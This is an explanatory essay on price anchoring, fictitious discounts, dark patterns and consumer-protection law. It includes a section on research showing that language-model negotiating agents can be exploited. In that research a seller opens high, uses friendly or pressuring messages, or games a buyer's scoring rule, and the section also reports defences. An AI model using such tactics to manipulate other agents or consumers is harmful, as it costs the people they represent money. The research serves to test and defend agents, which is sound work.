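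The evidence for anchoring in general is stronger. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combined 1,280 comparisons of high and low anchors and found an average difference of 0.825 standard deviations, which stayed large after corrections for publication bias. Effects were weak or absent when people merely happened to see a number. The average covers all kinds of judgement, however, and the effect on prices may be smaller, because people have more information when they price a bottle of wine than when they guess the height of a monument. A seller probably can't gain much from a number that buyers know to be random, and does better with one that looks like evidence of what the product is worth.

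### "Was $160, now $80"

Suppose a shop has sold headphones at $80 all year and puts up a sign that reads "was $160, now $80". Mara may take the earlier price as evidence that other people thought the headphones were worth $160. The number may also anchor her own estimate of their value, or she may enjoy getting a bargain, judged against $160 as a reference point. Richard Thaler called that enjoyment transaction utility.

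*Bargain Hunters Beware* (2019) reports Donald Ngwe's study of fictitious earlier prices at the outlet stores of a large US fashion brand. Some products were made for the outlets and had never been sold elsewhere, but their tags still showed an "original price". For each extra dollar of invented original price, customers paid 77 cents more on average. Better-made products may have had higher original prices, which could explain some of this effect. Frequent customers responded least and occasional ones most, as one would expect if people rely on the tag when they know little about the brand.

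Ngwe then showed people a handbag on sale for $40, with both its true original price and the one the shop displayed. People rated the bag's quality and the deal more highly when the true price was higher. Raising only the displayed price made the seller seem dishonest but had no other effect. If the displayed price worked as an anchor, it should have raised ratings even when people knew it was false, so this suggests that invented prices work mainly because customers believe them. However, the study measured only ratings, not purchases.

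Some sellers on Amazon have raised a product's price while adding a higher "list price" that they had not shown before, so that the increase looked like a discount (University of Florida, 2022). Buyers of vacuum cleaners paid 23% more on average than they would have a day earlier, and sales rose. After a few days the sellers lowered the price again and removed the list price. More than a quarter of the vacuum cleaners had carried such a discount at some point.

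### When an earlier price informs and when it misleads

A true earlier price can be useful to a buyer who would never have paid it. Armstrong and Chen (2017), in *Discount Pricing*, consider a firm that sells first to enthusiasts, who can judge quality, and later to casual buyers, who can't. Enthusiasts pay a high price only for a good product, so casual buyers can learn about quality from the earlier price.

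The table converts one of their examples to dollars. Half the customers are enthusiasts, and casual buyers value the same headphones half as much as enthusiasts do. Better headphones cost more to design.

| | Worth to enthusiasts, and first price | Earlier price the firm reports | Later price | Worth to casual buyers | Profit per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law requires honesty | $150 | $150 | $75 | $75 | $56.25 |
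| No law, sceptical buyers | $100 | Buyers ignore it | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| No law, trusting buyers | $100 | $200 | $100 | $50 | $75 |

In the last case, the firm advertises 50% off without having cut the price. Casual buyers pay $100 for headphones worth $50 to them, because they believe the law prevents false claims. If all buyers are sceptical, the firm cannot prove that its product is good, so it makes a worse one and earns less than it would under an honesty rule. Firms that sell to sceptical customers should therefore welcome such a rule. Armstrong and Chen infer that a seller who opposes it thinks its customers are naive.

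In this example, an honesty rule stops customers from overpaying and improves the headphones, while teaching customers to distrust discounts would only stop the overpaying. But such a rule can also do harm, as Armstrong and Chen show for a shop clearing unsold stock. Later buyers will pay more if the first price was high, because a product that failed to sell at $200 may still be good, while one that failed at $50 probably isn't. A shop that has to report its first price truthfully therefore has a reason to raise it, and then misses sales to the early customers who value the product most.

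### Why competition has not ended the practice

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) stopped enforcing its guidelines on fictitious prices about fifty years ago. It reasoned that shoppers can easily look up prices and that competition would drive out deception, according to *Competition and the Regulation of Fictitious Pricing* (Staelin, Urbany and Ngwe, 2023). Fictitious pricing spread instead. For *Manipulative Marketing Is Now the Norm*, Consumers' Checkbook tracked expensive items at 25 large retailers for six months, and 21 of them usually or often offered the "sale" price more than half the time.

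Staelin and colleagues build their explanation on evidence that comparison prices affect how much people search as well as what they choose. Suppose an honest shop sells the headphones for $75 with no sign, and its rival sells them for $80 with a "was $160" sign. A shopper who sees the rival's sign first may think she has found an exceptional bargain and stop looking. She never learns about the $75 price, so the honest shop gains nothing from being cheaper. It can attract shoppers like her by inventing an earlier price of its own. Competition discourages deception only if customers compare prices, and a false discount makes them less likely to do so.

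### What the law requires

The FTC's guides on deceptive pricing have been in place since 1964. A shop may advertise a former price if it openly and genuinely offered the product at that price for a reasonably substantial time, even if nobody bought it. In the guides' example, a retailer normally sells pens for $7.50. He asks $10 for a few days, knowing he will sell few or none, and then advertises pens that "were $10" for $7.50. The FTC treats this as deceptive, although the ad is literally true.

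Because there is little federal enforcement, customers have mostly had to sue. Consumer Reports' *When are sales too good to be true* describes settlements of $50 million by JCPenney and $50.8 million by Justice, a girls' clothing chain. Such cases can depend on whether customers would have bought the goods anyway, which is hard to prove. Some retailers have successfully argued that shoppers don't take the earlier prices seriously, but Ngwe's results suggest that many do. *The Battle Against Faux Discounts* reports that New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a rule requiring discounts to be real reductions from a real price.

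Since May 2022, the European Union has required a shop that announces a price reduction to state the lowest price it charged in at least the previous 30 days, instead of leaving open what counts as a genuine earlier price. Member states may make exceptions, for example for perishable food. If a shop raises its $80 headphones to $120 for a week and then returns to $80, the lowest earlier price is $80, so the shop can't announce the return as a reduction.

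Some shops printed the lowest price of the past 30 days but calculated the discount from another price. The German supermarket chain Aldi Süd advertised bananas at €1.29 as 23% off their previous price of €1.69. Smaller text gave the 30-day low, which was also €1.29. In September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a shop must calculate an advertised reduction from the 30-day low, which meant that the bananas were not reduced.

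Authorities and courts applied these rules more firmly in 2025. In July, France's consumer protection authority fined the online fashion retailer Shein €40 million for misleading practices, mainly false discounts. Of the offers the authority checked, 57% had no reduction, 19% had a smaller reduction than advertised, and 11% had a price increase. In October, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled against the discount chain Netto over a coffee advertisement that gave the lowest price from the previous 30 days only in an unclear footnote.

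The 30-day rule is easy to check but crude. A shop that holds genuine sales every two or three weeks must measure each discount from the last sale price, even if it charges the higher price most of the time. A dishonest shop can charge $120 for a month, accept that it will sell little, and then legally advertise a third off. The rule also covers only the shop's own earlier prices. A seller who raises the headphones from $80 to $98 and adds a manufacturer's list price of $120 may not have announced a reduction, so a regulator would probably have to rely on the general ban on misleading practices.

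## Anchors and gain-loss frames used on language-model negotiators

A buyer who is easily swayed by a high first price could have a language-model agent negotiate instead. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart already uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate contracts with thousands of suppliers. Although an agent doesn't get tired or embarrassed, the seller's first price may influence it too, because it learned to bargain from text that people wrote and it reads that price before it answers.

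### A seller told to open high

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, tested this mainly on models from 2024. A buying agent and a selling agent, each with a target price, bargained over 161 products from the classified-advertising site Craigslist. In the baseline condition, neither agent received advice on tactics. In a second condition, the researchers told the seller to open above its target, and in a third they also warned the buyer about this tactic. They ran 322 negotiations per condition, two for each product.

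They scored each deal by how close the price was to the buyer's target:

buyer's utility = 1 − (price − buyer's target) / (0.7 × (seller's target − buyer's target))

The buyer's utility is 1 if it pays its target price and 0 if it pays a price 70% of the way from its target to the seller's. In one example, the buyer wanted an apartment for $1,530 and the seller wanted $2,550, so the zero point was $2,244. Without the tactic, the seller opened at $2,550 and they agreed on $2,150, a utility of 0.13. With it, the seller opened at $2,750 and they agreed on $2,450, a utility of −0.29. The researchers used the zero point only for scoring and did not tell the agents about it, so a negative score doesn't mean the buyer broke its instructions.

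| Buyer | Average utility, no advice | Seller told to open high | Buyer also warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.41 | −0.35 |
| GPT-4 | 0.20 | −0.34 | −0.21 |
| Llama 3 | 0.42 | −0.21 | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.02 | −0.39 | −0.19 |
| o1 (seller: GPT-4o) | 0.21 | −0.19 | 0.01 |
| QwQ (seller: Qwen2.5) | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

For GPT-4o, the average price rose from 73% to 99% of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's just because the seller asked for more.

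The last two buyers, o1 and QwQ, are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they reply. The results only partly support Takenami and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning reduces anchoring. Without a warning, o1 lost about as much utility as GPT-4o. QwQ lost about 0.25, compared with 0.41 for Qwen2.5, the model it is based on.

In the experiment, telling a seller to open high raised the price these buyers paid. The instruction may also have made the seller bargain harder in later rounds, so the result doesn't establish that the number itself changed the buyers' judgement.

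### Later tests of the first price

Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of the opening price in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*. They built nine simulated markets, and in the simplest one they set the seller's first price for a camera at either $550 or $520.

| Buyer | Average price after $550 | Average price after $520 | Average price when the buyer opened |
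|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

Each extra dollar in the seller's first price added 42 cents to what Gemini 1.5 Pro paid, 49 cents for Gemini 1.0 Pro and 18 cents for Gemini 1.5 Flash, all of which are now old models. Orr and Guthrie estimated the effect on people at about 50 cents. Oh and colleagues suggest that buyers do better by naming a price first, but Flash paid more when it did.

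In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) at the software company Salesforce had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate a more complicated deal, a car purchase with ten terms, including price, delivery date, model and warranty. They gave each side random weights for how much each term mattered, and ran 100 negotiations in each of four conditions. A buyer who cares a lot about the model and little about the price should accept a higher price to get the car she wants, so the final price should depend on the weights. In 123 negotiations over sedans, the final price depended only weakly on the weights and closely followed the first price either side proposed.

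Telling an agent what the other side wanted did not reliably help it. When only the seller received a ranked list of the buyer's priorities, the buyer's average utility rose from 0.650 to 0.719 and the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402, on a scale where 1 is the best possible contract. The seller often identified the buyer's priorities correctly in its written reasoning, but it tended to concede them without getting much in return.

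A high first number doesn't always pull the final price towards it. In *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), both sides knew that a house had an asking price of $240,000. The buyer privately valued it at $235,000 and the seller at $225,000. People settled at a median of $230,000. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, each bargaining against a copy of itself, settled at $225,000, further from the asking price. As a seller, GPT-4.1-mini often revealed its minimum early, and a buyer who knows the minimum has little reason to care about the asking price.

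### Why matching first and final offers do not prove bias

Liang and Xu tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations. A buyer and a seller had to agree on how many units the buyer would order and how much it would pay in total. Only the buyer knew whether average demand was 80 units or 40. When the buyer made the first offer, the correlation between the first and final figures was 0.911 for quantity and 0.862 for payment.

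Two agents with no bias could produce an even higher correlation, so this one does not by itself show anchoring. Each unit cost $30 to make and sold for $60, so an extra unit was worth making only if the chance of selling it was at least one half. Demand was as likely to be above its average as below it, so the best quantity was the average. If the buyer honestly asked for 80 units when demand was high and 40 when it was low, and the seller agreed, the correlation would be exactly 1.

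Buyers in the experiment came close to this. They opened at 77.8 units on average when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low, so sellers got useful information from their first offers. Buyers also gained little by opening, averaging 54.1% of the profit when they opened and 52.8% when the seller did.

An aggressive opening offer may earn a negotiator more than an honest one. Gemini 3 Pro often began by claiming 82–92% of the available profit. Against GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max, it averaged 67% of the profit as a buyer and 48% as a seller, more than either of them got in the same role against other companies' models. But Gemini chose its own openings, so the researchers can't separate the effect of those openings from that of the rest of its bargaining style.

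The car study raises a similar problem. Both agents were copies of one model, so they may have shared an idea of what a sedan costs, which could have influenced both the first and final prices. The first price can't have revealed much about the agents' weights, though, since the weights barely predicted the final price.

Random anchors would rule out these explanations, because a randomly drawn price carries no information about demand, costs or priorities. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated counterpart that could be used for such a test. It follows fixed rules, draws its opening price at random, and can negotiate with different agents under the same conditions. They used it to compare 13 mostly recent agents over 1,800 negotiations each.

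Even with random openings, a difference in final prices would not by itself show bias. Suppose a seller will accept $400 and in each round closes a fifth of the gap between its price and $400. If it opens at $550, its next prices are $520 and $496. If it opens at $520, they are $496 and about $477. A buyer that always accepts the third price pays about $19 more after the higher opening, even if the opening never affected its estimate of the product's value. This could explain some of the difference in the camera experiment.

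A better test would measure the buyer's first counter-offer and vary what the buyer knows. Researchers would tell some buyers that the opening price was drawn at random and that the seller's later prices would not depend on it. Those buyers should ignore the opening price, so they would show bias if their counter-offers still rose with it. If counter-offers rose only when the seller had chosen the price, the buyers would be treating it as evidence, and researchers would have to ask whether they gave it too much weight. Among the models that Shah and colleagues tested, sellers with poor alternatives opened about as high as those with good ones, so an opening price deserved little weight as a sign of the seller's position.

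As with human buyers, the right defence against an anchor depends on why it affects the agent. Knowing what similar goods cost helps an agent that treats an inflated opening price as evidence of value, but an agent that responds to meaningless numbers needs a way to keep them out of its calculations.

### Gains, losses and ownership

An agent can be open to anchoring without being loss-averse, so loss aversion needs its own tests. Findings on loss aversion appear to conflict. Takenami and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gaurav Suri and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 showed an endowment effect and a framing effect, meaning it chose differently when the same options were described in another way. Shah and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ross, Kim and Lo, who adapted games from behavioural economics and found that language models were less loss-averse than people.

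Both findings could be right, because a lower λ can make the endowment effect much smaller without removing it. In the loss-aversion formula with η = 1, lowering λ from 3 to 1.5 cuts an owner's asking price for a mug from twice its value to 1.25 times its value, and raises a buyer's offer from half its value to 0.8 times its value.

Language models are also hard to test with famous experiments. Descriptions of the mug experiments are common in their training text, so a model may give the textbook answer to a question about mugs and then behave differently when it trades. A more convincing test would use an unfamiliar good and have agents act for owners, buyers and choosers like those in Kahneman and colleagues' experiments.

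Even then, a high selling price would not always be a mistake. If Mara would hate to part with her bicycle, an agent that asks for more represents her correctly. But if she would happily take less, the agent serves her badly by asking for more only because the prompt says "your bicycle".

The bargaining experiments described here show that a counterpart's wording can cost an agent money, though none offered agents the same terms worded once as a gain and once as a loss. In some of Zhang and colleagues' negotiations, the counterpart's messages gave clues to how tough it was, which should have helped the agent. Yet all 13 agents captured a smaller share of the available gain, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points, than when the messages gave no such clues. The researchers think that friendly messages led agents to concede too much and that pressure disrupted their bargaining.

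Agents also reported being pleased with bad deals. Takenami and colleagues gave them a satisfaction questionnaire designed for people. In 32 of the 50 cases they examined, GPT-4o buyers reported higher satisfaction when the seller opened high, although they paid more. The researchers suggest that these buyers saw the price cut as a success, much as a shopper enjoys a discount from an inflated earlier price. This explanation fits their apartment example poorly, because the buyer got $400 off the opening price when the seller didn't open high, and only $300 off when the seller did. Whatever the explanation, checking the price is safer than relying on the agent's opinion of how the talks went.

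A developer can also build a reference point into an agent by accident. Oh and colleagues score a buyer on how far the price is below the most it would pay, how far it is below the seller's first price, and how closely the product matches what the buyer wanted. They chose the weights for these three measures by asking 180 people which of two negotiations was better. The score predicted people's judgements better than profit alone did, but it rewards the buyer for a discount from the first price, which the seller picked.

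Suppose a camera costs the seller $400 and the buyer would pay up to $500. If the seller opens at $550 and they agree on $450, the two price terms add 1.09 to the buyer's score. If the seller opens at $700 and they agree on $460, the terms add 1.11. A buyer agent that maximises this score would prefer the second deal, even though it pays $10 more. A seller that knew about the score could exploit the agent just by opening at a higher price, even if the agent calculated everything correctly.

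### Defences that researchers have measured

Warning the buyer is the easiest defence, but its effect varied by model in the experiment by Takenami and colleagues. It recovered about a sixth of GPT-4o's loss, compared with half for o1 and all for QwQ, which are both reasoning models. Reasoning therefore seems to help most when the buyer knows what to look for. In practice, the user rarely knows whether a seller has inflated the price, and an agent that distrusts every opening offer may lose deals with honest sellers.

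A fixed reservation price gives the agent a firm limit, such as the most Mara will pay. Zhang and colleagues gave every agent one and included negotiations in which no price could satisfy both sides. Twelve of the 13 agents never made a deal in these negotiations, and the other made one in 0.17% of them.

Weaker models are less dependable. Liang and Xu told their agents to reject any contract that would lose them money, but 36% of negotiations between copies of GPT-4o-mini ended in a loss for one side, compared with none between copies of the companies' best models. Liang and Xu recommend checking profits automatically before a weaker agent can sign anything. This check works however the seller has influenced the agent, as long as the seller can't change the figures used in the check.

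A limit prevents the worst deals but leaves room for poor ones. If Mara will pay up to $300 for a bicycle and the seller would take $200, an agent that pays $295 has stayed within her limit. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the agents that nearly always closed a deal when one was possible captured between 52% and 69% of the available gain. An agent may even treat the limit as a target. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a buyer with a $56 budget that first offered $50, then raised its offer straight to $56 when the seller asked for $60.

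Another approach takes the choice of price away from the model. Oh and colleagues tested a method that raises the buyer's bid in equal steps from 50% to 100% of its budget, whatever the seller says. The seller's first price can't affect these bids, but the buyer also can't adapt to the seller. Against DeepSeek-V3.2, buyers using this method closed only 36% of single-product deals, compared with 96% for buyers that chose their own bids.

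Oh and colleagues had more success prompting buyers to estimate the seller's cost and calculate how a possible deal would score. Against the same seller, the average score rose from 1.58 to 1.75, and buyers still closed 97% of deals. Because the score includes the discount from the seller's first price, a higher score doesn't prove that buyers resisted the anchor. The calculation would be a safer guide if it left out that discount.

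In the car study, Cosentino and colleagues required both sides to plan their trades by stating, before each offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in return. This did not bring deals closer to the best available combinations of terms. When both sides knew each other's priorities, the share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20%.

The largest measured improvement came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error using numerical rewards. Liu and colleagues trained a buyer based on Qwen3-30B on 802 products. The buyer received a reward of 1 for getting the price down to the seller's cost, 0 for paying its whole budget or failing to reach a deal, and −1 for bidding over budget. On 128 new products, its average reward rose from 0.013 to 0.766, and the rate of over-budget bids fell from 10.35% to 0.10%. GPT-5.4, without this training, never bid over budget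 but averaged only 0.402 because it overpaid within its budget.

The buyer first learned to open with very low offers, and many talks failed. It later learned to make better-judged offers and argue for them, and it closed about 90% of possible deals. For the product with the $56 budget, the trained buyer opened at $10 and paid $30.

The training also helped the buyer against sellers unlike the one it had practised on. Against sellers that insulted it, the trained buyer earned a reward of 0.499, compared with 0.126 for GPT-5.4. Against sellers that refused nearly every offer, it earned 0.117 and GPT-5.4 earned almost nothing. When GPT-5.4 was the seller, Liu and colleagues report a reward of 0.408 for the trained buyer and 0.182 for GPT-5.4 as buyer. They also give 0.408 as the trained buyer's average saving per completed deal, but the two figures can't be equal because a quarter of the talks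 failed. If 0.408 is the saving per completed deal, the reward was closer to 0.31, still well above GPT-5.4's.

These results show that the trained buyer is good at setting its own anchor, but they don't show whether it can ignore someone else's. Buyers in the experiment also saw the product's list price. Varying that price at random, while holding the budget and the seller's cost fixed, would show how much it still influences the buyer. Sellers could be trained in the same way, and Liu and colleagues did not test their buyer against such a seller.

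## Dark patterns and sludge, and what the law forbids

In most online shops, the seller sets the price and designs the page, including which boxes are already ticked, the wording of the button for refusing, and how many screens a customer has to get through to cancel.

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users into choices against their interests or intentions. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010. Sludge is friction, such as forms or waiting, that makes a choice harder to carry out. A subscription that takes one click to start and a long phone call to end involves both.

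A dark pattern can use the same technique as a nudge. An employer that automatically enrols new staff in a pension and a shop that pre-ticks the box for product insurance both rely on inertia, and both leave people free to decline. The difference is whether the people who keep the default are better off for it. Sludge doesn't require bad intentions, as difficult tax forms show, and it can even protect people. For example, the British regulator deliberately added friction by making car dealers wait two days before selling GAP insurance.

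### Designs and the weaknesses they use

In *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) used a program to visit about 11,000 popular English-language shopping websites, add products to the basket and go to the checkout. They searched the text it collected and found 15 types of dark pattern. The table gives their counts for eight designs, with the main weakness each can exploit.

| Design | Weakness | Cases found |
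|---|---|---|
| A dearer version preselected or pushed in a pop-up | Inertia, anchoring | 67 |
| An item added to the basket unasked | Preference for the status quo | 7 |
| A "free trial" or single payment that hides a subscription | Inattention | 14 |
| A refusal button such as "No thanks, I like paying full price" | Shame, framing | 169 |
| A countdown timer | Fear of missing a bargain | 393 |
| A message that stock is low | Fear of missing a bargain | 632 |
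| A fee revealed at the last step | Attachment to the purchase | 5 |
| A subscription that is hard to cancel | Effort | 31 |

A single design can exploit several weaknesses at once. One flower shop preselected its largest bouquet, which made it both the default and the anchor for judging the smaller ones. Another shop added an unrequested $3.99 greeting card to a customer's order, which made keeping the card the status quo.

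Mathur and colleagues attribute the success of fees revealed late in a purchase to the sunk cost fallacy, in which people carry on because of the effort they have already put in. Another possible explanation is the attachment effect, because by the last step the customer expects to own the product. Car dealers use the same effect when they quote a low price and raise it after the buyer has agreed.

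Cancellation pages often warn subscribers that they will lose their benefits. Suppose Mara pays $15 a month for a membership worth $10 to her, and is used to both the payment and the benefits. With η = 1 and λ = 3, staying gives her 10 − 15 = −5. Cancelling gives her 15 − 3 × 10 = −15, because the lost benefits count three times as much as an equal gain, so she stays. The warning draws her attention to the loss and leaves out the $15 she would save.

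Mathur and colleagues link no bias to subscriptions that are hard to cancel, and the effort of cancelling can keep even a rational customer from leaving. But it works much better on someone who puts off chores. Suppose Mara also pays $15 a month for a streaming service she never watches, and she gives anything that happens after today half its normal weight. If cancelling is a chore she would pay $10 to avoid, she does it today, because waiting a month feels as bad as losing half of $15 + $10, or $12.50. If the firm adds enough screens to raise that $10 to $20, waiting feels like losing only $17.50, so she leaves it until next month, when she makes the same calculation. Someone without this present bias would cancel at once in both cases. The extra screens can therefore bring the firm $15 a month for as long as Mara keeps believing that she will cancel next time.

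### How common dark patterns are

Mathur and colleagues found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, about 11% of those they visited, and more popular sites were more likely to have them. They call this a lower bound, because they analysed only text and only the pages up to the checkout. Their program also never subscribed to anything, so it would have missed most obstacles to cancelling, and the 31 cases in the table are a poor measure of how common those are.

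The researchers checked the countdown timers for several days and found that 157 of the 393 were false, either restarting with the same offer or running out while the offer continued. They also identified 22 companies that supply ready-made dark patterns, so a shop can use them without knowing any psychology.

Official checks have found higher rates. In a sweep that the European Commission reported in January 2023, authorities checked 399 online shops for three kinds of dark pattern and found at least one in 148 (37%). In 2024 an international network of consumer authorities examined 642 websites and apps that sold subscriptions, and found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76%. By late 2026 the Commission put the share above 80% for popular shopping sites and apps, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*. Each check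 covered different sites and used a different list of dark patterns, so these figures don't show that the problem has grown.

### How much they change choices

Luguri and Strahilevitz's *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021) reports the best-known experiment on how well these designs work. The researchers told a representative sample of American adults that they had been enrolled in an identity-theft protection plan, and varied what people had to do to decline it. Participants believed their own money was at stake, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, but nobody paid anything and the researchers told them the truth at the end.

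The control group could accept or decline. In the mild version, people could either accept, which was marked as recommended, or see "other options". Those who chose "other options" then had to state that they did not want to protect their data or credit history. The aggressive version added pages about identity theft that people could not skip for several seconds, followed by a confusingly worded final question.

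In the control group, 11.3% kept the plan, compared with 25.8% in the mild group and 41.9% in the aggressive group. If the control group shows how many people wanted the plan, more than half of those who kept it in the mild group (14.5 of the 25.8 percentage points) would have declined a plain offer, as would nearly three quarters of those who kept it in the aggressive group.

The aggressive version made many people angry, but the mild one did not. The 2019 draft of *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* infers that firms using mild designs make substantial profits. It also reports that less educated people were significantly more susceptible to the mild version than well-educated people were. These results suggest that regulators should worry about the less blatant designs, which draw fewer complaints and most affect people who may be least able to afford the charges. But the experiment ended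 after one session, so it doesn't show how many people would have cancelled when the first bill came.

In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested designs separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to refusing worked best. Loaded wording and claims about other customers worked moderately well, while messages urging people to act at once did not increase sales. Timers were one of the most common designs in the crawl by Mathur and colleagues, so shops may be relying on a design that does little. But the experiment was a poor test of urgency because it sold a plan that anyone can buy at any time. A timer might work better on a discounted television.

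Price made little difference to how many people signed up once the researchers used dark patterns. This removes one of the usual checks on overcharging, because a seller can raise the price of a plan that customers are trying to decline and lose few of them.

### Amazon Prime and the click-to-cancel rule

The United States has no general federal ban on dark patterns. The FTC relies mainly on its power to stop "unfair or deceptive" practices and on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010. That law covers subscriptions that treat a customer's silence as consent to further charges. It requires online sellers to disclose the important terms, get the customer's express informed consent and provide a "simple" way to stop the charges (Mondaq, *FTC Seeks Comment On Updates To Negative Option Marketing Rule*, 2026).

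In June 2023 the FTC sued Amazon over its Prime membership programme. It accused the company of hiding the price and automatic renewal, and of labelling the button for declining "No, I don't want Free Shipping". Members who wanted to leave had to go through a confusing series of pages that Amazon called "Iliad", after the long Greek poem (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

Before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon's sign-up process had broken the law and said two executives could be personally liable for violations proven in court, according to Value Added Resource's *Amazon, FTC Agree To $2.5B Settlement In Prime "Dark Patterns" Lawsuit*. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion. Fortune (2025) reports that $1 billion was a civil penalty and $1.5 billion was for refunds to about 35 million customers, who could get up to $51 each.

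Prime costs $14.99 a month, so the largest refund covers less than four months of unwanted membership. Amazon's subscription revenue was more than $12 billion in the second quarter of 2025, so the whole settlement equals about 19 days of that revenue. Amazon must now let members cancel easily by the method they used to join, and an independent monitor checks that it does. The company said it had already largely followed these terms for several years (California Insider, 2025). Because the case settled, the court never decided how long a cancellation route can be before it stops being "simple".

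The FTC's "click-to-cancel" rule of October 2024 would have required every seller to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up, and possible through the same medium. A federal appeals court struck the rule down on 8 July 2025, shortly before its main requirements would have taken effect, because the FTC had skipped a required preliminary analysis of costs and benefits. The court did not decide whether the rule was a good one.

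A 1973 rule applies again, but it covers only plans like a book club that sends a volume every month unless the member says no. In March 2026 the FTC restarted its rulemaking by asking the public whether a new rule is needed and what it should contain. According to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking With New Questions, New Branding* (2026), the agency reports more than 90 complaints a day about such subscriptions in 2025, up from 33 in late 2020. Part of the rise could be because people have more subscriptions.

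A subscriber's rights depend on where she lives. More than 30 states have their own automatic renewal laws (Mondaq, *FTC's Negative Option Rule Revived*, 2026), and New York City announced click-to-cancel rules in July 2026 (Bode, *click to cancel*, 2026).

### European and British rules

Since 2014, European Union law has required shops to get a customer's express consent to any payment beyond the main price. If a shop relied on a box that she had to untick to avoid the payment, she can get the money back. But she has to notice the charge and ask for a refund, which someone who overlooked the box may never do. Mathur and colleagues found a British electronics shop that added product insurance to the basket when a customer chose a laptop, although the rule applied in Britain at the time.

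The Digital Services Act bars online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that this leaves a large gap. The ban doesn't apply to a shop that sells its own goods, because it isn't a platform, or to anything that the EU's older law on unfair commercial practices or its data protection law already covers.

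On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed to close this gap with the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the older law. The act would ban manipulative interfaces for every business that sells to consumers, and it lists ten dark patterns that would be illegal in all circumstances. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *European Commission Proposes Major Reform Of Consumer Protection Law* (2026) explains that authorities would not have to show that a listed design influences behaviour. The list includes preselected extras, wording that presents refusal as the wrong choice, repeated requests to reconsider, and designs that make refusal disproportionately difficult.

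The proposal treats free trials more strictly than ordinary renewals. Before a trial becomes a paid subscription, the business would have to remind the customer and get her express agreement to continue. Without that agreement, she would owe nothing, according to Libnanews' *Entrapped subscriptions* (2026). This reverses the default, so a customer who forgets her trial would lose the service rather than be charged. For automatic renewals of contracts lasting six months or more, the business would only have to send a reminder between a month and 14 days beforehand, so the contract would still renew if the customer missed the reminder. Businesses that let people sign up online would also have to let them cancel online.

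Under the European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, a business whose AI agent makes contracts for a consumer would have to ask her at first use whether she wants to confirm every purchase or only some, such as those above a certain price (Jones Day, *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law*, 2026).

In the largest cross-border cases, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. None of this is law yet. Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate the text, and the rules would apply only 12 months after it enters into force. Shortly before the proposal appeared, Legal 500's *Inside The EU's Planned Digital Fairness Act* (2026) predicted that this would not happen before the end of 2028.

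The proposal would let adults switch off addictive features such as endless autoplay, but some critics object to the proposal for leaving them on by default. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* quotes a Dutch member of the European Parliament who calls this a "historic mistake". The Social Democrats want such features to start only with the user's explicit consent. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects more broadly that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. The evidence on defaults supports the critics, since many people who would like autoplay off will never look for the setting.

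Britain passed subscription rules in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. They require businesses to give clear information before the sale, send reminders before a trial ends and at regular intervals afterwards, and let customers leave without unnecessary steps. Customers also get 14 days to cancel after signing up, and again when a free trial turns into a paid contract or a long contract renews. The government postponed these rules and said in 2025 that they would begin in autumn 2026 at the earliest. Other parts of the Act took effect in April 2025, and the competition authority can now fine companies up to 10% of global turnover for unfair practices without going to court.

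### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

False statements are the easiest cases for a regulator. The law in most places already forbids a countdown timer that restarts when it reaches zero, for example. But a timer with a real deadline can hurry customers just as much, and designs that manipulate without deceiving are harder to prosecute, according to Built In's *How Much Can We Regulate Dark Patterns?*. Strahilevitz says in the article that the term "unfair" gives the FTC more latitude than "deceptive" does.

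Mathur and colleagues count a design as a dark pattern only if it subverts a customer's decision for the shop's benefit. They exclude a right of return and multiple photographs of a product, although both encourage people to buy. But a generous return policy can still leave a buyer worse off once she has grown attached to the product, so we often can't tell from the design alone whether it harms her.

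A ban on listed designs spares regulators from proving harm, but they have to decide in advance what to list. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Publishes Long-awaited Digital Fairness Act* (2026) gives two examples of wording that the proposal could ban for shaming customers: a button that makes them say they don't like good deals, and the message "We're sad to see you go", which most people would consider merely polite. The Commission could update the list without a new law, which would help it keep up with new designs but leave businesses less certain about what they may do.

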